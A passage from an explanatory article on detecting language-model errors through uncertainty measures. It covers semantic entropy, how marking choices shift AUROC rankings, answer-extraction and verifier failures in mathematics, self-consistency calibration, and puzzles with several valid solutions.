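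The classifier became less accurate when its training and test questions came from different datasets, but semantic entropy beat it even when they came from the same one. Farquhar and colleagues take this as evidence that confabulations are a major category of error, because a classifier can in principle learn to recognise any kind of mistake, including consistent errors, yet a score designed only for confabulations did better. The argument would be stronger if semantic entropy also beat a better classifier, since 400 examples is a small training set for a classifier that uses a model's hidden states. Farquhar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because the AUROC counts every wrong answer, including errors the method is not designed to detect.

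### Checking a biography claim by claim

A paragraph contains many facts, and two versions of it may agree on some and differ on others. Generating each sentence again does not solve the problem, because one version may describe a person's family where another describes their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turned each claim into questions with short answers:

1. GPT-4 splits a biography into separate factual claims.
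2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim could answer, in two batches of three.
3. It answers each question three more times, in as few words as possible, with the biography up to that point in the prompt.
4. An NLI model groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning, which gives a discrete semantic entropy for the question.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's uncertainty score.

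If more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the method gave that question the maximum uncertainty.

The test covered 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other detailed coverage. Their biographies contained 150 claims, of which the researchers judged 45 to be false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC and AURAC than either an adapted version of P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) was slightly more accurate only after the system had rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims. Most of the method's errors came from poorly chosen questions, which sometimes missed an obvious part of the claim. The test shows that the approach can work, but it is too small to measure accuracy precisely. The method also requires 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for this dataset.

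Another approach needs less computation because it uses only the original text and the model's token probabilities. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues tested a score of this kind, called claim-conditioned probability, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2025). It replaces individual tokens in a claim with the model's own alternatives and checks whether the meaning changes. On 2,499 claims from Mistral 7B's biographies of famous people, it had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for the plain probability of the claim's tokens and 0.62 for P(True). They left out sampling methods because a newly sampled biography may not mention the claim at all, a problem that the questions in the GPT-4 test were meant to solve.

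### Independent comparisons

Vashurin and colleagues also compared scores for whole answers, using base versions of Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. They evaluated each score by its prediction rejection ratio, which is the improvement in average quality from discarding the most uncertain outputs first, divided by the improvement from a perfect ranking. A score that ranks outputs perfectly gets 1, and a random one gets 0.

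The table compares semantic entropy with two alternatives. The probability of the model's answer needs no extra samples. The degree-matrix score measures how strongly the samples entail one another on average, without grouping them.

| Output length in characters | Answer probability | Semantic entropy | Degree-matrix score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
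| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

For very short answers, the score that takes the least compute predicts errors best of the three. A model has few ways to word a one-word answer, so the probability of the text is close to the probability of its meaning. A sentence can have many equivalent wordings, each with a low probability, so sampling is more useful there. However, the table does not isolate the effect of length, because the longer outputs come mostly from translation, summarisation and worked arithmetic, while the shortest include many multiple-choice answers.

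On the two ordinary question-answering datasets, TriviaQA and CoQA, the degree-matrix score predicted errors best for both models. Sampling methods fell well behind on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, where the options leave little room for varied answers. P(True) was usually no better than chance, possibly because the models were too small to assess their own answers.

In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 scores on short answers from newer models, including Qwen3 and Llama 3.2. They averaged each score's rank over seven measures and three datasets covering trivia, arithmetic and programming. The degree-matrix score and a related graph score ranked highest, followed by answer probability.

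The detailed results for Qwen3-1.7B, the smaller of the two Qwen3 models, suggest that this ranking is a poor guide to how well each score detects wrong answers to factual questions. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy, the degree-matrix score and a simple count of meaning groups all had an AUROC of 0.70. Perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability of an answer's tokens and needs no extra samples, had 0.71. The degree-matrix score had a much lower calibration error than semantic entropy, at 0.50 against 0.66. That difference depends largely on how the researchers converted each score to a scale from 0 to 1, and a different conversion could change it without changing how each score ranks the answers.

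*Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) compared uncertainty measures on models that answer questions about audio recordings. Semantic entropy and its discrete version were the most consistently strong measures on tests of understanding and reasoning, but the ranking was less stable on tests of trustworthiness.

The experimental set-up can affect results more than the choice of score. Semantic entropy predicted errors on TriviaQA far less accurately in Hoche and colleagues' experiments, which let models answer at any length, than in the first experiments. Most of these comparisons also use models with fewer than 40 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the strongest models now in use.

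### How marking changes the ranking

An AUROC depends on which answers the researchers count as correct. Kuhn and colleagues marked an answer correct if its Rouge-L was above 0.3. Rouge-L measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference, in order but not necessarily side by side. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", recall is 1 because the answer contains the whole reference, but precision is 1/6 because only one of its six words matches. The usual combined score is 2 × 1 × (1/6) / (1 + 1/6), or 0.29, so the correct answer counts as wrong. This mattered less in 2023, when the answers were short, and the results were similar with other marking rules, including exact matching.

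Mistakes in marking answers right or wrong, if unrelated to the uncertainty score, pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5 but do not favour any method. For example, if half the answers are right and 10% of the marks are randomly wrong, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74.

Marking errors distort an evaluation more when they depend on the same property as the uncertainty score. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens with answer length. Rouge-L tends to mark long answers wrong, and sequence probability makes long answers look uncertain. Sequence probability therefore seems to predict the model's errors when the answers were correct but marked wrong.

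Santilli and colleagues compared seven ways of marking answers, using four models, four datasets and eight uncertainty scores. The ranking of the scores changed with the marking method. Answer length alone was competitive with real uncertainty scores when answers were marked by word overlap or embeddings, but it came last when a language model marked them. As a check, four people each marked 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed with them most closely.

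Using a single language model as the judge also leaves some noise in the measured AUROC. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of judge could produce a standard deviation of up to 0.04, which is larger than many of the gaps between published methods. Averaging the AUROC over four varied judges roughly halved the standard deviation.

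They also measured how much a researcher could gain by choosing the marking method that most favoured a particular score. The table shows how often each score ranked in the top three of those tested:

| Score | Average of several judges | Most favourable marking |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 56% | 67% |
| Semantic entropy, not normalized | 13% | 33% |
| Probability of the most likely answer | 38% | 69% |
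| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| P(True) | 25% | 38% |

Length-normalized semantic entropy reached the top three more often than any other score with the fairer marking, although the probability of a single answer could appear to match it when the marking was favourable. Length came last in the tests by Santilli and colleagues, but it still reached the top three in 31% of cases with several judges, so it may help predict errors on certain datasets.

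Some results are less fragile. When McCabe and Huang repeated their comparison using yes-or-no marks from a language model, they got essentially the same results.

### Stated confidence after longer reasoning

Reasoning models can write out several possible answers before giving a final one. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested whether this makes the models' stated confidence as informative as semantic entropy. They used DeepSeek R1-32B, which is based on Qwen-32B, and 270 questions, of which 126 required recalling a fact and 134 required mathematics.

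To measure semantic entropy, the researchers sampled ten short answers without reasoning and had GPT-4o-mini group them by meaning. To measure stated confidence, they had the model reason for a fixed number of tokens before giving one answer and its confidence as a percentage. If the model ended its reasoning early, the software added "Wait" to make it continue.

The results for the factual questions were:

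| Method | Average tokens generated | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
| Stated confidence, 200 tokens of reasoning | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |

With about 200 tokens of reasoning, stated confidence came close to semantic entropy, although accuracy barely changed. The reasoning helped the model separate its right answers from its wrong ones without helping it recall many more facts. Across all 270 questions, the gap at this budget was still wider, with an AUROC of 0.72 for stated confidence and 0.88 for semantic entropy. The AUROCs also cover slightly different sets of errors, because semantic entropy scored the most common of the ten answers and stated confidence scored the single answer after reasoning.

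Podolak and Verma attribute the improvement to the model exploring alternative answers, either in separate samples or within one chain of thought. They think the model has no reliable internal confidence to report without this exploration, and that its stated percentage summarises how much the alternatives disagree. They tested this by giving only the reasoning text to GPT-4o-mini, which estimated the probability of each possible final answer. After about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, the entropy of these estimates had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.85 for DeepSeek's stated confidence.

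This shows that the text contains a useful signal, but the signal may already have existed before the model wrote it. The model was instructed to reason about its confidence as well as its answer, and in a published example it writes "My confidence is high" before finishing. The second model may therefore have relied partly on such remarks instead of the variety of answers considered. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.57, so they often ranked questions differently. Kossen and colleagues' probes predicted semantic entropy from hidden states before the model had written any answer, which suggests that some information about uncertainty exists internally. A more cautious conclusion is that the model cannot express this information well without reasoning first.

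### Questions with several readings

Samples can also disagree because a question is unclear. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?" A model that knows the winner in every sport might still name a football team in one sample and a tennis player in the next, which would make semantic entropy high.

Researchers call uncertainty that comes from the question or the world aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge epistemic. Farquhar and colleagues did not try to separate the two. The distinction matters in practice because a model should ask for clarification when the question is unclear, but look up the answer or decline to give one when it lacks the knowledge.

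One way to separate them is to generate several clarified versions of the question and sample answers to each. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* also uses several models and divides the total entropy into three parts:

total = ambiguity + disagreement between models + remainder

The ambiguity term is how much clarifying the question is expected to reduce the entropy of a model's answers. The remainder is the average entropy of a single model's answers once the question is clear.

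Semantic entropy can give the same score to an ambiguous question and to a clear question that the model is unsure how to answer. Suppose a question has two equally likely readings, and a model always gives one answer to the first and a different answer to the second. Its answers to the original question split evenly, so the total entropy is 0.69. The entropy for each clarified question is zero, so ambiguity accounts for the whole total. If the question is clear and the model's answers still split evenly between two alternatives, the total is also 0.69, but none of it comes from ambiguity.

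The paper tested this on AmbigQA, a set of search questions that includes 1,141 with several readings and 830 with one. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote five clarifications of each question. Two of the groups of models consisted of fine-tuned versions of one Gemma model, and the third combined four different models. The first three columns of results give AUROCs for detecting ambiguous questions, and the last three give AUROCs for detecting wrong answers to the unambiguous ones:

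| Score | Ambiguity: Gemma E2B | Ambiguity: Gemma E4B | Ambiguity: four models | Errors: Gemma E2B | Errors: Gemma E4B | Errors: four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, original question | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Ambiguity term | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Disagreement between models | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Remainder | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

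Semantic entropy for the original question did not distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones. The ambiguity term did so only moderately well, and its performance depends on whether the generated clarifications match what people might have meant. For clear questions, ordinary semantic entropy predicted errors better than any of the three parts, so splitting it into parts has no benefit there.

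The paper treats the remainder as randomness that no better model could remove. That would be right for a question about the next roll of a die, but most factual questions have one fixed answer once their meaning is clear. If a model still gives scattered answers to such a question, it probably does not know the answer, which would explain why the remainder predicts errors well. The disagreement term measures only the ignorance that makes models differ from one another, and misses cases where they are all unsure in the same way.

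Generating answers to every clarification takes a lot of computation, and those answers can reflect gaps in the model's knowledge as well as ambiguity. *From Answers to Interpretations* therefore estimates ambiguity from the question's possible readings, without answering them. A system could use this estimate to ask for clarification first and measure semantic entropy only once the question is clear. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) argues that medical question answering needs a fast method of this kind, because ambiguous questions make total-uncertainty scores much less reliable and generating many clarifications takes too long.

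*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that semantic uncertainty scores predict errors better when combined with information about whether the question is ambiguous. A high score is weaker evidence of an error on an ambiguous question than on a clear one. However, the paper's models for this task need examples that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear, which many subjects lack.

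Clarifying a question does not help if it is already clear but has several correct answers, as with the earlier request to name a composite number. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) criticises semantic entropy for treating this variety of answers as uncertainty.

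## Mathematics: grouping solutions by final answer

Two solutions to a mathematics problem can use different methods and still reach the same number. A program can group solutions by comparing only their final answers, which is easier than judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Because equality between numbers is an equivalence relation, exact comparison gives the same groups whatever order the answers come in. The program still has to find the final answer in each solution's text and recognise different ways of writing the same value.

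### From a written solution to a value

Software usually works in three steps:

1. **Extraction** finds the final answer. The prompt tells the model to put it in a box or after a fixed phrase such as "The final answer is".
2. **Normalization** removes differences that do not affect the value, such as dollar signs and extra spaces.
3. **Comparison** checks whether two answers are equal. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which presents Google's Minerva models, used the algebra program SymPy to subtract one answer from the other and test whether the difference simplifies to zero.

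Suppose ten samples give these answers:

| Answer as written | Number of samples | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 1 | 0.75 |
| 6/8 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 0.67 |

Grouping the answers by exact string gives a largest share of 0.4 and an entropy of 1.47, so the model looks undecided. Grouping them by value raises the largest share to 0.8 and lowers the entropy to 0.50.

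Partial success gives intermediate values. If the software cannot read "75%" and puts it in a group of its own, the share is 0.7 and the entropy is 0.80. If it discards the answer, the share is seven out of nine, or 0.78, and the entropy is 0.53. Discarding is reasonable for a formatting problem, but a solution may also lack an answer because the model ran out of tokens on a hard problem, and dropping that sample removes evidence of uncertainty.

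### Where extraction and comparison fail

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives examples of failure at every step. The software behind the company's public ranking of open models relied on one fixed closing sentence, so it missed answers introduced in other ways, such as "So it's 1/9". It could not read "100%", intervals or matrices, and it reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to 0. In a grouping method, that last error could put different equations in the same group. When comparing answers, the software treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different, and did the same with "k = 1" and "1".

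Hugging Face replaced this software with a new checker, Math-Verify, and rescored 3,751 models on 1,324 hard problems. The average score rose by 4.66 percentage points. Scores for DeepSeek's models nearly tripled, mainly because the old software could not read their boxed answers. Math-Verify can still make mistakes on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers, according to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025).

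Some equivalences depend on the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", and of 0.5π and 90° in geometry. A rule that converts percentages to decimals can also separate equivalent answers. If a question asks for a percentage, "75" and "75%" mean the same thing, but the rule changes only the second, to 0.75.

Symbolic comparison also has a theoretical limit. Richardson's theorem (1968) shows that no program can decide in every case whether an expression built from functions such as sine, the exponential and absolute value is always zero. This rarely matters for school problems with numerical answers, but simplification can fail to show that two complicated expressions are equal.

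Checkers that use fixed rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested three of these checkers on answers from a DeepSeek model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers, and this figure tended to be lower for stronger models. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined 226,000 answers that another checker had rejected, and two language models both classified 38.5% of them as correct. A manual check of 200 answers from this group found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in an answer, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other.

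Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, removed the need for a judge by rewriting correct answers in ways that cannot change their value. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of the checkers were Math-Verify with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. With the default setting for LaTeX, the standard notation for typesetting formulas, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and even a full stop after the answer could lead to rejection.

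These tests compare a model's answer with a reference, whereas grouping compares a model's answers with one another. Samples from one model often share a format, so equivalent samples are probably separated less often than these figures suggest. But using the same checker to group samples and to grade them can make low agreement look better at predicting errors than it is, the same problem as with SINdex's encoder.

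Numerical tolerance causes the opposite problem. One checker that Xin tested accepts numbers that differ by up to 0.01%, which helps with rounded decimals. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct value was below 10,000, and accepted every one when the correct value was 10,000 or more. In a counting problem, this would group off-by-one errors, which are common, with the right answer. Matching is also no longer transitive, since 10,000 matches 10,001 and 10,001 matches 10,002, but 10,000 does not match 10,002.

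A language model can replace the fixed rules. The prompt in *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tells a model to treat 0.75, 3/4 and 75% as the same answer and to find the most common one. It also includes an example in which "12" is extracted from "12 square centimeters". If applied literally, that rule would group 12 square centimetres with 12 square metres. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses a model to compare complex answers in pairs, then groups the equivalent ones and accepts a majority only if at least five of eight answers agree. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) requires strict numerical equality for science problems but takes units into account.

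Model judges recognise more forms of an answer than rule-based checkers but also accept more wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a test on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. A compromise is to apply the rules first and ask a model only about the answers they reject. In tests by Huang, Zeng and colleagues, this method accepted about three percentage points more of the correct answers, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were still correct.

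### Why agreement between solutions can be evidence

Majority voting over sampled solutions was first used to improve accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled many chains of thought for each problem, extracted the final answers and chose the most frequent one. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the solution's length-normalized probability gave almost the same accuracy, 74.1%, because the model assigned similar normalized probabilities to all its solutions.

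In the same experiments, the share of samples that agreed with the majority answer was strongly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, so Wang, Wei and colleagues also proposed using low agreement as a sign of low confidence. Their measure is the agreement share, with samples grouped by final answer.

One of the paper's examples shows why agreement might indicate a correct answer. Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and the question asks how far apart the stops are. The model's most likely solution subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sample subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 to get 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, also getting 25. Several valid methods lead to 25, while mistakes can lead to many different numbers.

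Agreement between solutions is stronger evidence that they are right when wrong solutions scatter over many answers. Suppose a model solves a type of problem half the time, and its wrong solutions spread evenly over ten wrong answers. Two independent solutions are both right with probability 0.25. They are both wrong and give the same answer with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.025. If they agree, the chance that they are right is therefore 0.25/0.275, or 91%. If every wrong solution gives the same answer, two solutions agree on that answer with probability 0.25, and the chance that two agreeing solutions are right is 0.25/0.5, or 50%.

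Using different methods does not help if they all start from the same misunderstanding. If the model reads "15 miles before the end" as "15 miles from the start", any correct arithmetic will put the stops 5 miles apart, and drawing more samples cannot fix this. Ten solutions may also be one method worded ten ways, which provides much less evidence than ten different methods.

### Early calibration tests

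Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Boosts Calibration for Math Reasoning*, tested three ways of turning groups of final answers into a confidence score between 0 and 1. For N samples, with n₁ in the chosen group, they are:

- **Group count:** 1 − (number of groups)/N
- **Group size:** n₁/N, which is the agreement share
- **Pairwise comparison:** the product of n₁/(n₁ + nⱼ) over all the other groups j

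When the ten answers above are grouped by string, the groups have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 members, and the three scores are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.28. When the answers are grouped by value, all three scores happen to be 0.8. Pairwise comparison gives a low score when a rival group is nearly as large as the largest group, and each additional rival lowers the score further.

The tests used 16 samples per question on GSM8K and on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice word problems. Each cell below gives the expected calibration error followed by the Brier score, and lower is better for both:

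| Score | GSM8K, Mistral 7B | GSM8K, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | MathQA, Mistral 7B | MathQA, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.127 / 0.267 | 0.195 / 0.198 | 0.350 / 0.309 | 0.273 / 0.272 |
| Group count | 0.092 / 0.186 | 0.075 / 0.092 | 0.331 / 0.336 | 0.128 / 0.215 |
| Group size | 0.148 / 0.185 | 0.085 / 0.086 | 0.091 / 0.225 | 0.035 / 0.171 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.248 / 0.229 | 0.110 / 0.096 | 0.052 / 0.220 | 0.054 / 0.174 |

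Group size is the safest choice across the two datasets. The group count does well on GSM8K, where a guessing model can produce many different numbers, but poorly on MathQA, where the five answer options limit the number of groups. With 16 samples, the group-count score on MathQA cannot fall below 0.69, however evenly the answers are spread.

On GSM8K with the base version of Mixtral, P(True) had a lower calibration error than any of the three measures, at 0.070 against 0.136 for the group count. Its Brier score was worse, at 0.201 against 0.157. Wang, Song and colleagues explain that most P(True) scores fell in a few bins, which makes the calibration error unreliable. They also found that eight samples were enough for group size and pairwise comparison, while the group count needed more.

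*Mirror-Consistency* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses minority answers to guide later solutions. The model solves the problem repeatedly, and after each solution the software compares the answer with the majority so far. If they differ, the model examines the two solutions and suggests what to check. The suggestion goes into a checklist in the prompt for the next attempt. Ten answers take 19 calls to the model.

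With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, Mirror-Consistency was right 86.7% of the time, against 85.4% for an ordinary vote over 20 samples. Its calibration gains were larger:

| Model and questions | Calibration error, ordinary agreement | Calibration error, Mirror-Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 0.081 | 0.039 |
| GPT-3.5, SVAMP | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| Qwen-turbo, GSM8K | 0.154 | 0.102 |
| Qwen-turbo, SVAMP | 0.196 | 0.103 |

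Higher accuracy can reduce calibration error when a model is overconfident, but it does not explain the whole reduction here. On SVAMP, Qwen-turbo's accuracy rose by 3.9 percentage points while its calibration error fell by 9.3. Reflection probably also breaks up some groups that agreed on a mistake. However, it makes later answers depend on earlier ones, so the share of solutions that agree on an answer no longer estimates how often the model would give that answer to the original prompt. One bad suggestion in the checklist could also lead several later solutions to the same error.

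### Reasoning models and harder problems

GSM8K and MathQA are easy for current models, which also reason at much greater length before answering. Del and colleagues (2026) found that agreement among sampled answers predicted correctness much better on contest problems than on grade-school ones. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three reasoning models. AIME is an American invitational contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and MMLU-Pro Math is multiple choice.

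| Problems | Stated confidence, one sample | Agreement, two samples | Agreement, eight samples | Both signals, two samples | Both signals, eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.687 | 0.633 | 0.707 | 0.777 | 0.824 |
| MMLU-Pro Math | 0.787 | 0.661 | 0.776 | 0.855 | 0.887 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.664 | 0.826 | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.941 |

The contrast was sharpest for Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose agreement among eight samples scored 0.880 on AIME but only 0.597 on GSM8K. A plausible reason is that a strong model gives the same answer in nearly every sample on an easy problem, whether that answer is right or wrong. Agreement then hardly differs between problems, so it does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. AIME problems leave more room for disagreement, and their answer format makes accidental agreement unlikely. But the AIME figures come from only 60 problems and have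 standard deviations of roughly 0.03 to 0.08.

Agreement and stated confidence complement each other especially well in mathematics, where Del and colleagues found them less correlated than in other subjects. Other signals may add less to agreement. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) combined agreement with five signals, including answer length, token probabilities and hedging language. Agreement was the strongest single signal, and the combination did no better than agreement alone on the four question sets not used for fitting.

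Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute when solutions are long. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reduces the compute needed by learning from many questions at once. If a model gives a certain answer 70% of the time, one new sample has a 70% chance of matching it. A single match or mismatch is a very noisy measurement of that percentage for one question, but thousands of them across questions can train a model to predict it. The paper reports that agreement tracked accuracy across 36 combinations of model and dataset, but cautions that agreement is not itself a probability of being correct.

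Tests on old problems can make agreement look more reliable than it is. If a model memorised a problem during training, its samples will agree and be correct, even if agreement is a poor guide on problems it has to solve. In *Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning*, Alwani and Wang found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce 54.6% of MATH-500 word for word. Agreement-based scores seemed to work on that set but collapsed on contests held after the model's training data ended. The good AIME results above come from different and stronger models, so the findings do not directly conflict, but some of those models may also have been trained on the AIME problems.

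To avoid shared mistakes, Alwani and Wang have a model from another family read only the problem and write a program that checks a proposed answer. Their strictest version accepted 171 of 498 answers on MATH-500, and all 171 were correct. On the newer contests it accepted only 3% to 12% of answers. The method is much more reliable than agreement among one model's samples, but it covers fewer answers.

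In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 problems from contests in 2025 and 2026. With 16 samples from each model, the majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the samples in only 43% of cases, so no way of choosing among them could have corrected the rest.

Ma and Zhang then drew eight more solutions from the same model and replaced the original vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer. This rarely happened when the threshold was five or six, and never when it was seven or eight. When the original vote was wrong, the new solutions most often failed to reach the threshold for any answer. This supports using low agreement as a warning sign, although it cannot supply the correct answer. A model can also agree with itself on a wrong answer, and *When LLMs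 Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) audits such cases on AIME contest problems.

Asking the same model to write programs worked better than asking it for more solutions. When an answer was changed only if at least six of eight programs returned the same new one, the method corrected 2.59 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. A program can avoid arithmetic slips and search through cases that would be tedious to write out, so its mistakes may differ from those in ordinary solutions. The experiment did not isolate the reason for the improvement, and a program based on a misread problem will still compute the wrong thing.

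### Invalid reasoning and proofs

Grouping by final answer treats a valid solution and a lucky one alike. A model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, and its solution counts as much as one that divides both numbers by 16. This may not matter to someone who needs only the value. But high agreement on 1/4 does not show that the method is valid, since crossing out the sixes in 26/63 would give 2/3, which is wrong.

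*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often a right answer can come with faulty reasoning, though its questions were about science. Of 105 outputs that had passed a step-by-step check, 87.6% had the right final answer. Another language model accepted the reasoning in 61.0% to 67.6% of the outputs, depending on how the researchers combined its verdicts. At least 20% of the outputs therefore had a right answer but reasoning that the second model rejected. Some of those rejections may be mistakes, since the second model did not have all the intermediate details and no person checked its verdicts.

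Proofs have no short answer to extract. If the task is to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational, every sample ends with the same conclusion, so grouping by conclusion gives an agreement share of 1 even if every proof is invalid. Grouping by argument would instead count two correct proofs as disagreeing if one used the parity of whole numbers and the other their prime factors. Wang, Wei and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their method needs a fixed set of possible answers, or some other good measure of whether two outputs agree.

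A model could instead judge each proof separately, but this is much harder than comparing two numbers. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes checkers that reject valid proofs for leaving out routine steps or for using an equivalent convention. In one case, a checker rejected a proof for building the Borel σ-algebra, a standard family of sets, from closed intervals instead of open ones, although both give the same family.

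Formal proof avoids this kind of judgement. The proof is written in a language such as Lean, and a small program, the kernel, verifies every step. One verified proof is enough, so there is no need to count how many samples agree. But as Gupta and Joshi point out, the kernel verifies only the formal statement, not whether that statement expresses the intended problem. They cite a method that translates answers into formal statements before proving them, and only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. Agreement could still be useful at the translation step. If a model translates the same problem several times, Lean can check a proof that two versions imply each other. This is mutual entailment established by proof instead of by an NLI model, and it too can fail if the model misreads the problem in the same way every time.

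## Puzzles: many valid solutions and few possible answers

Agreement between sampled answers is informative when a problem has one correct answer and many possible wrong ones. Many puzzles lack one of these features. A number puzzle may have several valid solutions, so a model's answers can vary even when its confidence is high. A yes-or-no puzzle has only two possible answers, so even guesses will often agree.

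### The Game of 24

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing to make 24, using each number exactly once. Suppose the numbers are 4, 4, 6 and 8, and a model gives these ten answers:

| Solution | Samples |
|---|---|
| (4 + 8) × (6 − 4) | 5 |
| 4 × (8 + 4 − 6) | 3 |
| (8 + 4) × (6 − 4) | 2 |

Every answer is valid, but the scores depend on which answers count as equivalent:

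| Rule for equivalence | Group sizes | Agreement share | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same string | 5, 3, 2 | 0.5 | 1.03 |
| Same algebraic form | 7, 3 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| Both valid | 10 | 1.0 | 0 |

String comparison treats answers as different even if they differ only in the order of two numbers. A model may copy this variation from its prompt. The prompts in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) include the first solution twice as a worked example, once with the brackets swapped.

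*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) removes such differences by grouping expressions by algebraic form. It sorts the terms of each sum and the factors of each product, and treats a − (b − c) and a − b + c as the same. The symbolic comparison used for final answers in mathematics would put every valid expression in one group, because they all equal 24. It would also include 6 × (8 − 4), which leaves out one of the fours.

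The right grouping rule depends on what the confidence is about. Grouping by algebraic form estimates how likely the model is to give the same solution again. Estimating confidence that an answer is right requires the last rule, which does not count switching between valid solutions as doubt. But applying that rule requires a short program to check which numbers an expression uses and what it equals. That program can already mark each answer right or wrong, so there is no need to measure agreement. The share of valid samples still shows how reliably the model solves the puzzle, but it measures accuracy rather than confidence.

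Without a checker, relying on agreement can lead to the wrong answer. If six of ten samples give different valid solutions and the other four all give the invalid expression 6 × (8 − 4), a majority vote picks the invalid expression. In *Which Answers Agree?*, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) calculate how accurate voting can be when only the number of correct samples is known, but they limit the result to tasks where all correct responses reduce to one answer.

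*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard Games of 24. A single chain of thought solved 4% of them on average, and voting for the most frequent answer among 100 samples solved 9%. At least one of the 100 samples was right in 49% of the games, so a checker would have found many solutions that the vote missed. Wrong answers were very common, so having several valid solutions explains only part of this gap.

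### How people and models choose among valid solutions

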